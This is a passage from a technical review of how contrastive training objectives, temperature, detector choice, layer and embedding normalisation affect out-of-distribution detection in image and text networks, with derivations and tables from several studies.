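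Moving an embedding can only raise this score, but it can raise it for unfamiliar inputs too. Suppose a familiar image has a similarity of 0.80 and an unfamiliar one has 0.70. If attraction raises them to 0.85 and 0.88, both images look more familiar and the detector now ranks them in the wrong order. Wang and Xiao prove that, without ties,

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{corrected pairs}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled pairs}),$$

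where attraction puts a corrected pair into the right order and a spoiled pair into the wrong one.

Wang and Xiao's first version combined the pulls of several classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the best number of steps raised AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the full ImageNet, even the best number lowered it by 1.6 points for near-OOD inputs and 3.1 for far-OOD inputs. They picked the best number after seeing the results, so these figures overstate how well the method works.

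The second version pulled each embedding only towards the class it already resembled most. The number of steps was chosen on one part of the ImageNet validation data, checked on another part and then applied unchanged to three other datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC without attraction | AUROC with attraction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 83.8% |
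| ImageNet-200 | 88.1% | 87.5% |

AUROC fell in all nine runs on the last three datasets. In the pairs responsible for the drop, attraction raised the unfamiliar image's similarity to its closest class more than the familiar image's. Images switching to the wrong class didn't cause the drop, because the most similar class stayed the same along all 20,205 paths checked.

Those are the pairs whose scores were nearly equal to begin with. Let *M* be the familiar score minus the unfamiliar score, and let *U* be the rate at which a small adjustment η increases that difference. Under smoothness conditions, Wang and Xiao show that

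$$\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}\bigg|_{\eta=0} = p_M(0)\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid M = 0],$$

where *p*_M(0) is the density of pairs with equal scores. They checked this with a separate adjustment that pushed embeddings slightly away from their class centres. The average change among the closest 5% of pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs pointed to an improvement on three datasets where mean AUROC fell. The changes were tiny, at most about 0.2 points, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than it supports any practical method.

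### Does the ratio reconcile the results?

The car example and the linear model prove that alignment can hide unfamiliar inputs, and Ray's experiment gives weak evidence that it sometimes does. Harun and colleagues' comparison of layers and the length-normalisation results suggest instead that alignment helps detection. CIDER also had both tight classes and good detection.

Stronger alignment can raise or lower the ratio δ/σ. A network trained on ordinary class labels can merge flower species while keeping flowers away from dogs, so σ can shrink faster than δ. But when an unfamiliar input differs in something that varies within a class or between altered copies, such as the colour of a car, alignment shrinks δ as well. This is consistent with FIRM's ablation, in which treating all the rotated copies as one group hurt detection.

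Under the normal model, AUROC depends only on δ/σ, so any change in detection implies a change in that ratio, which makes it easy to explain a result this way after the fact. None of these studies measured δ and σ separately before and after increasing alignment. NC1 can't replace those measurements, because it compares the spread within classes with the distance between familiar classes and includes no unfamiliar inputs. Wang and Xiao's results also show that the normal model can fail, since the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores can widen while AUROC falls if pairs with nearly equal scores switch to the wrong order.

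## How does temperature trade uniformity against tolerance of similar examples?

A low temperature spreads embeddings evenly but pushes apart images that show the same thing, while a high temperature lets similar images stay close but crowds the whole set together. Experiments that measured detection at several temperatures have had conflicting results about which is better, partly because temperature affects much more than uniformity.

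### How the loss shares out repulsion

Write *s*_ij for the cosine similarity between an anchor *i* and a negative *j*, *s*_ii for its similarity to its positive, and *P*_ij for the exponential of *s*_ij/τ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the positive and all negatives. Differentiating the contrastive loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k \neq i} P_{ik}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{1}{\tau}P_{ij}.$$

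The pull towards the positive equals the total push away from the negatives. Each negative's share of that push is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

A negative with a similarity of 0.8 therefore gets e^(0.6/τ) times the push of one with a similarity of 0.2. This ratio is about 5,300 at a temperature of 0.07, 3.3 at 0.5 and 2.4 at 0.7.

Suppose the negatives for a photograph of a frog include ten other frogs, each with a similarity of 0.8 to it, and 4,000 unrelated images with a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.07, the ten frogs together receive 99.6% of the repulsion. At 0.2 they receive 12%, and at 0.5 only 1.2%.

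In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) derived these shares and examined the two extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest negative matters, and the push stops once the positive is closer than that negative. Networks trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature approaches infinity, every negative gets the same push, and the loss depends only on average similarity, which is a poor measure of spread. Training with this loss produced networks that classified images poorly.

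### The dilemma

Instance discrimination gives the network no information about which images show the same thing. Wang and Liu point out that swapping the embeddings of two images, along with those of their altered copies, doesn't change the loss, even if the swap moves a frog from a group of frogs to a group of trucks. Similar images end up close together only because the network has difficulty telling them apart. A low temperature works against this grouping because it makes the loss push an image mostly away from its nearest neighbours, which often belong to the same class.

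Wang and Liu call this the uniformity–tolerance dilemma. They define tolerance as the average similarity between images of the same class. The table gives their results for networks trained without labels. The first two measures are for CIFAR-10, and accuracy comes from a linear classifier.

| Temperature | L_uniform | Tolerance | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −3.86 | 0.04 | 79.8% | 51.8% |
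| 0.3 | −3.60 | 0.18 | 83.3% | 56.4% |
| 0.7 | −3.17 | 0.33 | 82.7% | 51.0% |
| 1.0 | −2.96 | 0.37 | 82.2% | 48.3% |
| Infinite | −1.68 | 0.61 | 74.8% | 39.3% |

Tolerance measures the same thing as compactness. It is the average similarity within a class, which equals the squared length of the class's mean embedding, so the average cosine between an image and its class mean is roughly the square root of the tolerance. On CIFAR-10, a typical image is therefore about 78° from its class mean at a temperature of 0.07 and about 52° at 1.0.

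Low tolerance isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and Liu also trained a network that pushed each image equally hard from its 4,095 nearest negatives and ignored the rest. Its tolerance on CIFAR-10 was only 0.03, but its accuracy was 84.8%, higher than at any temperature in the table. Images of one class can be far apart and still be closer to one another than to images of other classes. The poor accuracy at 0.07 may therefore come from concentrating the push on a handful of neighbours rather than from low tolerance itself.

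### Training with labels

The constant-density argument predicts that low temperatures will hurt detection when there is one normal class. The prediction is less clear with labels. For equal classes, the theoretical minimum of the supervised loss is the same at every temperature, so any effect of temperature must come from training that stops short of this minimum or from how the network treats new inputs.

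CIDER should benefit from low temperatures. Its negatives are the means of other classes, so strong repulsion doesn't push two images of frogs apart. A low temperature also concentrates the dispersion loss on the closest pairs of classes. If the mean for cats has a cosine of 0.75 with the mean for dogs and 0 with every other class mean, dogs get about 1,800 times the weight of any other class at a temperature of 0.1, but about twice the weight at 1.0. Ming and colleagues varied CIDER's temperature on CIFAR-100 and found that relatively small values gave the best detection, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

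Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend with SupCon in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*. They varied the temperature from 0.001 to 0.5, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. AUROC tended to rise with temperature under SupCon and changed less under instance discrimination.

One possible reason is that low temperatures make SupCon discard too much information. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-100 with SupCon and measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the embeddings use. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 increased effective rank from 16 to 32 and classification accuracy from 24% to 34%. The extra dimensions could help detect a new class that resembles familiar ones, but the paper did not test this.

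Feng and colleagues' trend also has less interesting explanations. The lowest temperature they tested was 0.001, where practically only the nearest negative matters, so part of the rise may just be recovery from temperatures too low for useful training. Their detector may also contribute. It uses optimal transport to match the training embeddings to a whole set of test embeddings at the lowest total cost, and flags a test input if its match is spread over many training examples. The matching weights contain a factor of e^(*s*/λ), where *s* is the similarity between a training embedding and a test embedding, so the constant λ acts as a second temperature. Changing the training temperature changes the range of similarities, and a fixed λ may suit some ranges better than others. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) varied only the temperature in the detection score, using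 models trained on images and text, and found little effect within a certain range.

### Temperature and the number of classes

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested ten temperatures on text in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. They further trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on a combination of SupCon and cross-entropy. They used three pairs of familiar and unfamiliar texts: newsgroup posts on 20 topics with sentences from a test of logical inference, film reviews labelled positive or negative with film reviews from another collection, and news articles with news articles on other topics. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 in per cent for a nearest-neighbour detector at six of the temperatures.

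| Temperature | Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 / 41.3 | 84.2 / 75.0 | 92.7 / 47.0 |
| 0.3 | 91.3 / 44.8 | 83.2 / 81.4 | 92.2 / 50.2 |
| 0.5 | 90.4 / 43.4 | 82.6 / 82.5 | 91.3 / 57.6 |
| 0.7 | 88.7 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 92.1 / 53.4 |
| 0.9 | 90.2 / 48.3 | 86.1 / 82.9 | 90.9 / 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 89.4 / 48.9 | 80.9 / 83.5 | 92.0 / 53.4 |

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that a temperature of 0.1 is best for the newsgroup posts and 0.7 for the film reviews. They reason that the newsgroup posts need a more uniform spread because they have more classes, while the two kinds of review are similar in meaning and need more tolerance. The newsgroup results favour low temperatures, but the film results don't support 0.7. AUROC was highest at 0.9 and FPR95 was lowest at 0.1, and none of the four detection scores they tried performed best at 0.7.

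The differences may also be mostly noise, because each figure comes from a single run. For film reviews, AUROC fell by 5 points between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0, a larger change than any steady trend in the table. For newsgroup posts, what appears to be the same setup at a temperature of 0.1 had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 34.9% in this experiment but 24.8% in the paper's main results. The batches also contained only four texts, so there were very few negatives for the temperature to weight differently.

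Further training mattered more than temperature. Without it, RoBERTa placed the newsgroup posts in one narrow cluster, with topic means only 1.5° apart on average, and the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 100%. The detector also reached 96.7% on film reviews, higher than after training at any of the ten temperatures. On news articles, where familiar and unfamiliar texts came from the same source, it reached only 81.6%, and training at any of the temperatures raised that score. A compact, non-uniform embedding was therefore enough to detect text from a different source, but detecting new topics within one source required separating the classes.

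### A small effect on anomaly detection

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect of temperature more precisely, using Reiss and Hoshen's mean-shifted loss on CIFAR-10. By their description, they treated one class as anomalous and the other nine as normal. Averaged over the ten classes, AUROC was 96.9% at a temperature of 0.1, 97.2% at both 0.25 and 0.5, and 97.0% at 1.0. These differences are very small but probably real, since the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.05 points for every class. The best temperature was 0.25 for seven classes and 0.5 for three.

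This method makes only small changes to a pretrained network, so temperature may have little effect on the embeddings. When Kim and Kim trained a network from scratch to classify photographs, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 increased accuracy by 3.7 points.

### Why temperature is an imperfect test

Wang and Liu found that as temperature rises, uniformity gets worse but alignment improves, because positive pairs become more similar. Training at a low temperature pushes away an image's closest negatives, which often resemble its altered copies, and this makes it harder to pull the copies together. If detection improves at a higher temperature, the cause could therefore be better alignment as well as lower uniformity.

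Temperature also determines how long a pair of images continues to affect training. Suppose the positive has a similarity of *C* and each of *M* negatives has a similarity of −*C*. Kim and Kim show that the size of the gradient with respect to *C* is

$$\frac{2M/\tau}{M + e^{2C/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1 and *C* = 0.5, the gradient is 0.0009 with one negative, so training has almost stopped even though the positive could still move much closer. With 511 negatives, the gradient is 0.45, about 500 times larger. The best temperature therefore depends on batch size, which also affects uniformity. A temperature that works well in one experiment may not work well in another.

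The effect of temperature could also depend on the detector. *Learning by Shifting* (2026), which trains contrastive networks on time series, suggests that low temperatures produce tight clusters but distort the arrangement of neighbours around them. If so, low temperatures should hurt nearest-neighbour detectors more than detectors that use class means. Uppaal and colleagues' newsgroup results don't fit this prediction, since their nearest-neighbour detector did best at low temperatures.

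Wang and Liu's experiments suggest a cleaner test. When they applied the contrastive loss to only the nearest 4,095 negatives, L_uniform on CIFAR-10 stayed between −3.86 and −3.89 as the temperature rose from 0.07 to 1.0. They measured only classification, but measuring detection on the same networks would show how much temperature affects it when uniformity barely changes.

### Letting the temperature vary

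Several methods try to escape the dilemma by changing the temperature during training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, set it from the current alignment:

$$\tau = \left[1 + \alpha(A - A_0)\right]\tau_0,$$

where *A* is the average similarity of positive pairs in the batch, *A*₀ is a threshold, α sets the strength of the adjustment and τ₀ is the base temperature. With τ₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and *A*₀ = 0, the temperature rises from 0.11 to 0.145 as the average similarity goes from 0.2 to 0.9. Early in training, a low temperature spreads the embeddings out. Later, an image's nearest negatives are more likely to show the same thing, so a higher temperature pushes them less. *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) instead adjusts the temperature for each example according to the network's confidence, within fixed limits around 0.1. Both papers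 concentrate on the quality of the features for tasks such as classification, so the effect on detection is unknown.

Kim and Kim remove the temperature altogether by replacing *s*/τ with

$$\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}.$$

This still pushes closer negatives away more strongly. Comparing slopes shows that, at similarity *s*, it acts like a temperature of (1 − *s*²)/2, which is 0.5 at *s* = 0, 0.18 at 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.95. In their anomaly-detection test, it reached an average AUROC of 97.3%, less than 0.1 points above the best fixed temperature.

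### Temperature as a measure of uncertainty

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Temperature as Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, use temperature as the detection score. For each input, their network outputs an embedding and one extra number, which sets the temperature for that input. A high temperature means that the input is unfamiliar.

To see why this might work, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0.6 to a single negative. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the same change raises the loss from 0.80 to 2.13. Training therefore favours low temperatures for images that are easy to match to their positives and high temperatures for those that are hard to match.

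The learned temperature doesn't depend on an input's distance from the training embeddings, so it could in principle detect unfamiliar inputs even if the embedding were perfectly uniform. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it had an AUROC of 96.4% on SVHN house numbers, compared with 82.9% for a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary contrastive network. On CIFAR-100, both had an AUROC of 74.6%. Learning the temperature also lowered classification accuracy from 77.5% to 75.0%.

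The method is trained only on familiar images, so nothing ensures that unfamiliar ones get higher temperatures. When Zhang and colleagues added the learned temperature to CLIP and used ImageNet as the familiar data, AUROC was 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.1% on SVHN, meaning the detector almost always rated these images as more familiar than ImageNet photographs. Reversing the score would fix those two cases but make the detector fail on LSUN scenes, where the original score's AUROC was 77.9%.

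## Does the answer depend on the detector and the layer?

The answer depends on both. With the same contrastive embeddings, one score can detect unfamiliar images barely better than chance while another detects them well. A network can also lose the signal in its final output but keep it in an earlier layer, or in the embedding length that normalisation removes.

### One network design, two scores

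In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, separately with cross-entropy, SupCon and MoCo, a form of instance discrimination. They scored each trained network in two ways. Each network's output was a vector of 128 numbers scaled to length one. Training took 300 passes through the data with a batch size of 256, and both contrastive objectives used a temperature of 0.07.

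The first score was a kernel density estimate over all the training embeddings, ignoring class labels. The second was the Mahalanobis distance, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Each cell of the table gives AUROC in per cent, first for the density estimate and then for the Mahalanobis distance. The last row averages all 16 pairs of datasets in the study, including datasets of clothing and Japanese characters.

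| Familiar, unfamiliar | Instance discrimination | SupCon | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 57.4 / 90.8 | 96.2 / 95.0 | 95.0 / 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.6 / 78.4 | 88.2 / 90.2 | 88.3 / 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 46.2 / 98.8 | 90.0 / 95.1 | 93.9 / 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 56.7 / 82.8 | 82.8 / 81.8 | 85.3 / 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 56.9 / 61.4 | 73.6 / 74.6 | 72.6 / 73.1 |
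| CIFAR-100, MNIST | 30.7 / 39.8 | 59.4 / 62.5 | 64.6 / 65.6 |
| Average of 16 pairs | 54.4 / 86.2 | 86.7 / 90.8 | 87.7 / 89.1 |

Switching from the density estimate to the Mahalanobis distance raised the average by 32 points for instance discrimination, 4 for SupCon and 1 for cross-entropy. With the Mahalanobis distance, instance discrimination had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy on SVHN, though its FPR95 was still worse (40.8% against 28.3%). Someone who tried only the density estimate would conclude that instance discrimination is useless for detection.

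The near-chance results are what the constant-density argument predicts. Keshtmand and colleagues scored the output to which the contrastive loss applies, and they used a temperature at which Wang and Liu had measured an almost even spread. But Keshtmand and colleagues didn't measure uniformity themselves. The cross-entropy networks also had one more layer between the scored output and the loss, so the objectives were compared at different distances from the loss.

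The answer also depends on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance brought instance discrimination within about 4 points of SupCon on SVHN, but left it 12 points behind on CIFAR-100. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that instance discrimination is suited to detecting far-OOD inputs, while detecting near-OOD inputs requires features that separate the classes.

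The MNIST results complicate this conclusion. Instance discrimination detected the digits better than the other two objectives when the familiar data were CIFAR-10 (98.8%), but did worse than chance when the familiar data were CIFAR-100 (39.8%). The digits look equally unlike both sets of photographs to a person, so a label such as "far" isn't enough to predict the result, even with the same objective and score.

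The near-OOD and far-OOD labels are also uncertain. Keshtmand and colleagues sorted dataset pairs by how readily an ensemble of three classifiers assigned the unfamiliar images to familiar classes, and they chose the cutoff by hand. CIFAR-10 with SVHN falls on both sides of this cutoff, although they treat it as a far-OOD pair.

### What the Mahalanobis distance recovers

A kernel density estimate uses ordinary distances, which depend mostly on the directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance instead gives more weight to directions in which a class varies little.

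Suppose the embeddings of one class have a standard deviation of 0.08 along 100 directions and 0.01 along the other 28. Unfamiliar images vary in the same way but are also shifted by 0.05 along one of the 28 narrow directions. The shift adds only 0.0025 to their expected squared distance from the class mean. Among familiar images, this squared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so using it to detect unfamiliar images gives an AUROC of about 0.51.

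After rescaling, the shift is five standard deviations long, so it adds 25 to the squared distance. Among familiar images, the rescaled squared distance has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. If the variation is Gaussian, this change to the score raises AUROC to about 0.84 without changing the embedding.

Class labels can also help the detector. Classes can be narrow in different directions, so the dataset as a whole may still vary equally in every direction. A single covariance matrix would then scale every direction equally, but a separate matrix for each class would still reveal the shift. An embedding can therefore look uniform overall and still support a good detector.

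The Mahalanobis score in this study uses both rescaling and labels, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Keshtmand and colleagues could have separated them by also fitting one Gaussian to the whole training set without labels. Without that test, their result doesn't show that rescaling alone would make instance discrimination work in the one-class setting, where there are no classes to tell apart.

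To measure how distinct the classes were, they fitted one Gaussian to each class and one to the whole dataset. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each class's Gaussian and the dataset's, which is zero when the two are identical, and summed the divergences over the classes. On CIFAR-10, the total was 44 for instance discrimination and 194 for SupCon. On CIFAR-100, the totals were 97 and 1,604, respectively.

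Dividing by the number of classes gives 4.4 per class for instance discrimination on CIFAR-10 but only 1.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classes were thus harder to distinguish from the dataset as a whole, so using the labels could help less. This fits the detection results, where the Mahalanobis distance raised the average for instance discrimination by 40 points with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and by 19 with CIFAR-100. The gain may also have been smaller on CIFAR-100 because it has only 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix in 128 dimensions has 8,256 separate entries to estimate.

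Keshtmand and colleagues also found that classifiers tended to assign unfamiliar images to the classes whose embeddings most resembled the whole dataset. Their explanation is that these classes depend on general features that many images share, so an unfamiliar image with those features is easy to mistake for a member of one of them.

### How many directions the embeddings use

Keshtmand and colleagues explain the difference between the two scores by spectral decay, a measure of how evenly the embeddings' variation is distributed over directions. They computed the singular values of the matrix of training embeddings, which measure its extent along each principal direction, and divided them by their sum to get proportions *p*₁, …, *p*_D. Spectral decay is the KL divergence between equal proportions and these:

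$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \log \frac{1/D}{p_i}.$$

A lower ρ means that more directions carry a substantial share of the variation. ρ is 0 when all the singular values are equal and about 0.55 when half of them are ten times as large as the other half.

Instance discrimination had the lowest ρ on all five training sets. SupCon had a lower ρ than cross-entropy on every set except CIFAR-100. Keshtmand and colleagues argue that many directions of variation hurt a density estimate, because unfamiliar images are then more likely to share features with familiar ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, the labels help identify which directions matter, so the extra directions become useful.

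The results only partly support this explanation. With the Mahalanobis distance, SupCon had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy on all the training sets where its ρ was lower. But it also had a higher AUROC on three of the five tests with CIFAR-100, where its ρ was higher. Instance discrimination had the most directions of variation, yet its average AUROC was the lowest of the three objectives with either score. Spectral decay alone therefore doesn't correctly rank the objectives by AUROC.

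Spectral decay also can't replace a measure of uniformity. A perfectly uniform embedding has a ρ of 0, but so does the earlier example of 129 collapsed classes in 128 dimensions.

### Why the backbone can keep the signal

The contrastive loss depends only on the output of the projection head, so it can make that output uniform without making the backbone features uniform. Suppose the backbone places familiar images evenly along an arc of a circle from −30° to 30°, and the head multiplies every angle by six. The head's output then covers the whole circle evenly, and a density score computed on that output is constant.

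Suppose an unfamiliar image lies at 60° in the backbone, 30° from the nearest familiar image. The head moves it to 360°, which is the same point as 0°, so it lands on top of familiar images from the middle of the arc. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag the image in the backbone but miss it in the head.

Sohn and colleagues' one-class experiments are consistent with this, since the uniformity of the head's output correlated less strongly with detection in the backbone than with detection in the head.

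An ideal detector could never do better on the head's output than on the backbone features, because the head computes its output from those features and can lose information about the input but not add any. Practical detectors aren't ideal, however, and the head can rearrange information into a form they use better. Harun and colleagues' projector, for example, gathered the classes into tighter clusters and improved detection. The better layer therefore depends on whether the head mainly spreads familiar images out or groups them by class.

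The layer and the score are also related. Suppose the backbone features *h* of familiar images are Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the head computes Σ^(−1/2)(*h* − μ). This operation, called whitening, gives the output equal spread in every direction. The squared length of the output is

$$\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)\|^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance in the backbone. Scaling the output to length one makes the familiar embeddings perfectly uniform and deletes exactly this number. A density score on the normalised output would be at chance, while someone who measured the Mahalanobis distance in the backbone, or merely kept the length of the head's output, might detect unfamiliar images well.

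### What normalisation discards

Unfamiliar images have unusually long embeddings in the whitening example, but they tend to have short ones in trained contrastive networks. In *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Le-Gia and Ahn (2023) trained a network only on normal images and tracked the lengths of embeddings before they were scaled to length one. The embeddings of both normal and unfamiliar images grew quickly for a few passes through the data and then slowly shrank. As training went on, the training images came to have longer embeddings than the unfamiliar ones.

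This is surprising at first, because multiplying an embedding by ten doesn't change a loss based on cosine similarity. Le-Gia and Ahn attribute the difference to alignment. They model the embeddings of all altered copies of one image as a Gaussian cloud whose mean is at distance μ from the origin. If the size of the cloud stays fixed, moving it further out makes the angles between its members smaller. They prove that the expected cosine between two copies increases with μ, and that

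$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \le \left(2\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - 1\right)^2,$$

where σ is the cloud's standard deviation along the direction of its mean and Φ is defined as before. To reach an average cosine of 0.9, for example, μ must be at least 1.95 times σ.

Training applies this pressure only to familiar images, so their embeddings can end up longer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a difference in length, because the network could instead shrink the cloud of embeddings without moving its mean, which reduces the angles just as well. The theorem also doesn't describe unfamiliar images, which never appear in the loss. Le-Gia and Ahn observed that unfamiliar images have shorter embeddings, and the theorem gives a plausible reason for this.

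Some detectors already use the difference. CSI multiplies the length of the test embedding by its cosine similarity to the nearest training embedding. Le-Gia and Ahn also use length during training, to separate normal images from examples of outliers.

LeJEPA also gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, but there the alignment penalty depends directly on length. Das and Chaudhari show that if all copies of image *i* have the same length ρ_i, the alignment term is proportional to

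$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i,$$

where *D*_i measures how much the directions of the copies disagree. Suppose one image has a disagreement of 0.1 and another has 0.4, and their embeddings must have lengths 15 and 17 in some order. Giving the shorter length to the second image makes the sum 118.9, while the opposite choice makes it 138.1. Alignment therefore favours short embeddings for images whose copies disagree, such as photographs of small or partly hidden objects.

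This pattern can't occur in an isotropic Gaussian. A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its directions are uniform, its lengths follow the chi distribution (the distribution of the length of a standard normal vector), and the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari turned each condition into a penalty and trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 80.0% with all three penalties, 81.0% without the independence penalty, and 78.9% with LeJEPA's own regulariser.

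Das and Chaudhari's final method, PolarReg, keeps the conditions on direction and length but allows an embedding's direction and length to depend on each other. It is therefore a useful test of whether length can reveal unfamiliar images when training pushes the directions towards uniformity. They trained a PolarReg network on ImageNet and flagged images with short embeddings. AUROC was between 80% and 95% for chest X-rays, retina scans and photographs of galaxies, and 99% for images they had heavily degraded by averaging the pixels in eight-by-eight blocks.

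The detector needs neither labels nor a comparison with training embeddings. PolarReg sets the distribution of embedding lengths in advance, which also determines the threshold. In 256 dimensions, 5% of familiar images should have embeddings shorter than about 14.8, whatever the training data.

The constant-density argument concerns only the directions of embeddings, so it doesn't apply to this detector, which uses their length. However, the length score missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which resemble the alterations that the network learned to ignore. The successful tests all used images very different from ImageNet photographs, so they don't show that length can detect a new class of everyday object. A familiar but confusing image may also have a short embedding. On ImageNet, classification accuracy was 76.7% over all images and 91.8% over the 10% with the longest embeddings, which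 suggests that length partly measures how easy an image is to recognise.

Discarding length can still be the right choice for other scores, as Müller and Hein found with the Mahalanobis distance. If unfamiliar images have short embeddings but a score rates short vectors as more familiar, length shifts the score in the wrong direction, and removing it is better than keeping it.

### Fifty-six models and 21 detectors

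Most of these experiments compare a few networks using one or two scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks were trained differently, for example with different alterations to the images, or with or without adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool the network).

The unfamiliar images came from eight datasets in four categories. The near-OOD images showed new objects similar to the ImageNet classes, and the far-OOD images included textures and wildlife photographs. The extreme category contained handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the synthetic category contained images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

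Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among these factors. An interaction in the table means the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the model–detector interaction is large because the best detector for one network can be a poor choice for another.

| Source of variation | Share of variance in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Category of unfamiliar images | 34.2% |
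| Model–detector interaction | 21.1% |
| Model | 9.7% |
| Interaction of all three | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector–category interaction | 5.3% |
| Model–category interaction | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The interaction between model and detector explains more of the variation than the model and the detector do separately. Its share rose to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, which were difficult for most detectors.

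Seven of the 56 networks began with contrastive or other self-supervised training, or with SupCon, and then learned a classifier on top. The next table compares them with an ordinarily trained network, the one in the adversarial series whose adversarial changes had size zero. The detection figures are averages over all detectors and unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
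| Ordinary | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| SimCLRv2 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 passes | 74.6% | 85.6% | 49.8% |
| MoCo v3, 300 passes | 72.8% | 85.3% | 50.6% |
| MoCo v3, 100 passes | 69.0% | 84.1% | 50.3% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| SupCon | 77.4% | 79.0% | 63.4% |

None of the seven had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary network, although SimCLRv2 and DINO had a slightly lower FPR95. SupCon had the best accuracy but the worst detection. In Keshtmand and colleagues' study, SupCon with the Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC. The two results are compatible because Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors, many of which use the classifier's outputs, and SupCon's average can be low even if one detector works well with it.

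The comparison also provides little evidence about uniformity. DINO and SwAV don't push negatives apart, so only five of the seven methods have a contrastive loss with a uniformity term. All the networks were tested without their projection heads, and Krumpl and colleagues didn't measure L_uniform in any layer.

One experiment measured how many directions the features use in an ordinary network and in three networks trained by more elaborate methods: MixUp, which blends pairs of images; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; and a recipe that combines both with further changes. All three methods raised accuracy but compressed the features into fewer effective dimensions, with less overall variation. The classifier's largest output also became worse at detecting wildlife photographs, with FPR95 rising from 30.6% for the ordinary network to 57.7%, 70.9% and 77.5% for the other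 three.

ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large activations, was one of the better choices with the ordinary network but a very poor one with the combined recipe, as its FPR95 rose from 16.8% to 88.6%. Detectors based on distances or on correlations between features were more stable. So compressed features were associated with worse detection in these networks, whereas Keshtmand and colleagues attribute the failure of the density estimate to a large number of directions. Neither study varied the number of directions alone.

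The layer may explain some of the stability. GRAM, a detector that examines correlations between features in shallow and deep layers, had an average AUROC across the networks only 1.7 points lower than on the original ResNet-50. Its mean rank among the 21 detectors was 6.5, compared with 5.2 for SCALE, the best. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that early layers keep information about simple differences, such as those between photographs and digits, that later layers may lose. But this explanation is uncertain because GRAM differs from the other detectors in the statistic it uses as well as in using more layers.

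Krumpl and colleagues' results also limit what one can infer about detection from classification accuracy, the measure Wang and Isola used to show the value of uniformity. Across all networks and detectors, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of ordinary training, then declined slightly.

Uniformity in a given layer is a property of the model, so in this study it could explain at most 9.7% of the variance, the share in the variance table that belongs to the model alone. For a claim about a specific detector and kind of novelty, the interactions that involve the model count too, and the limit rises to 42.8%. These limits apply to one architecture and one training set, and measured uniformity might explain much less.

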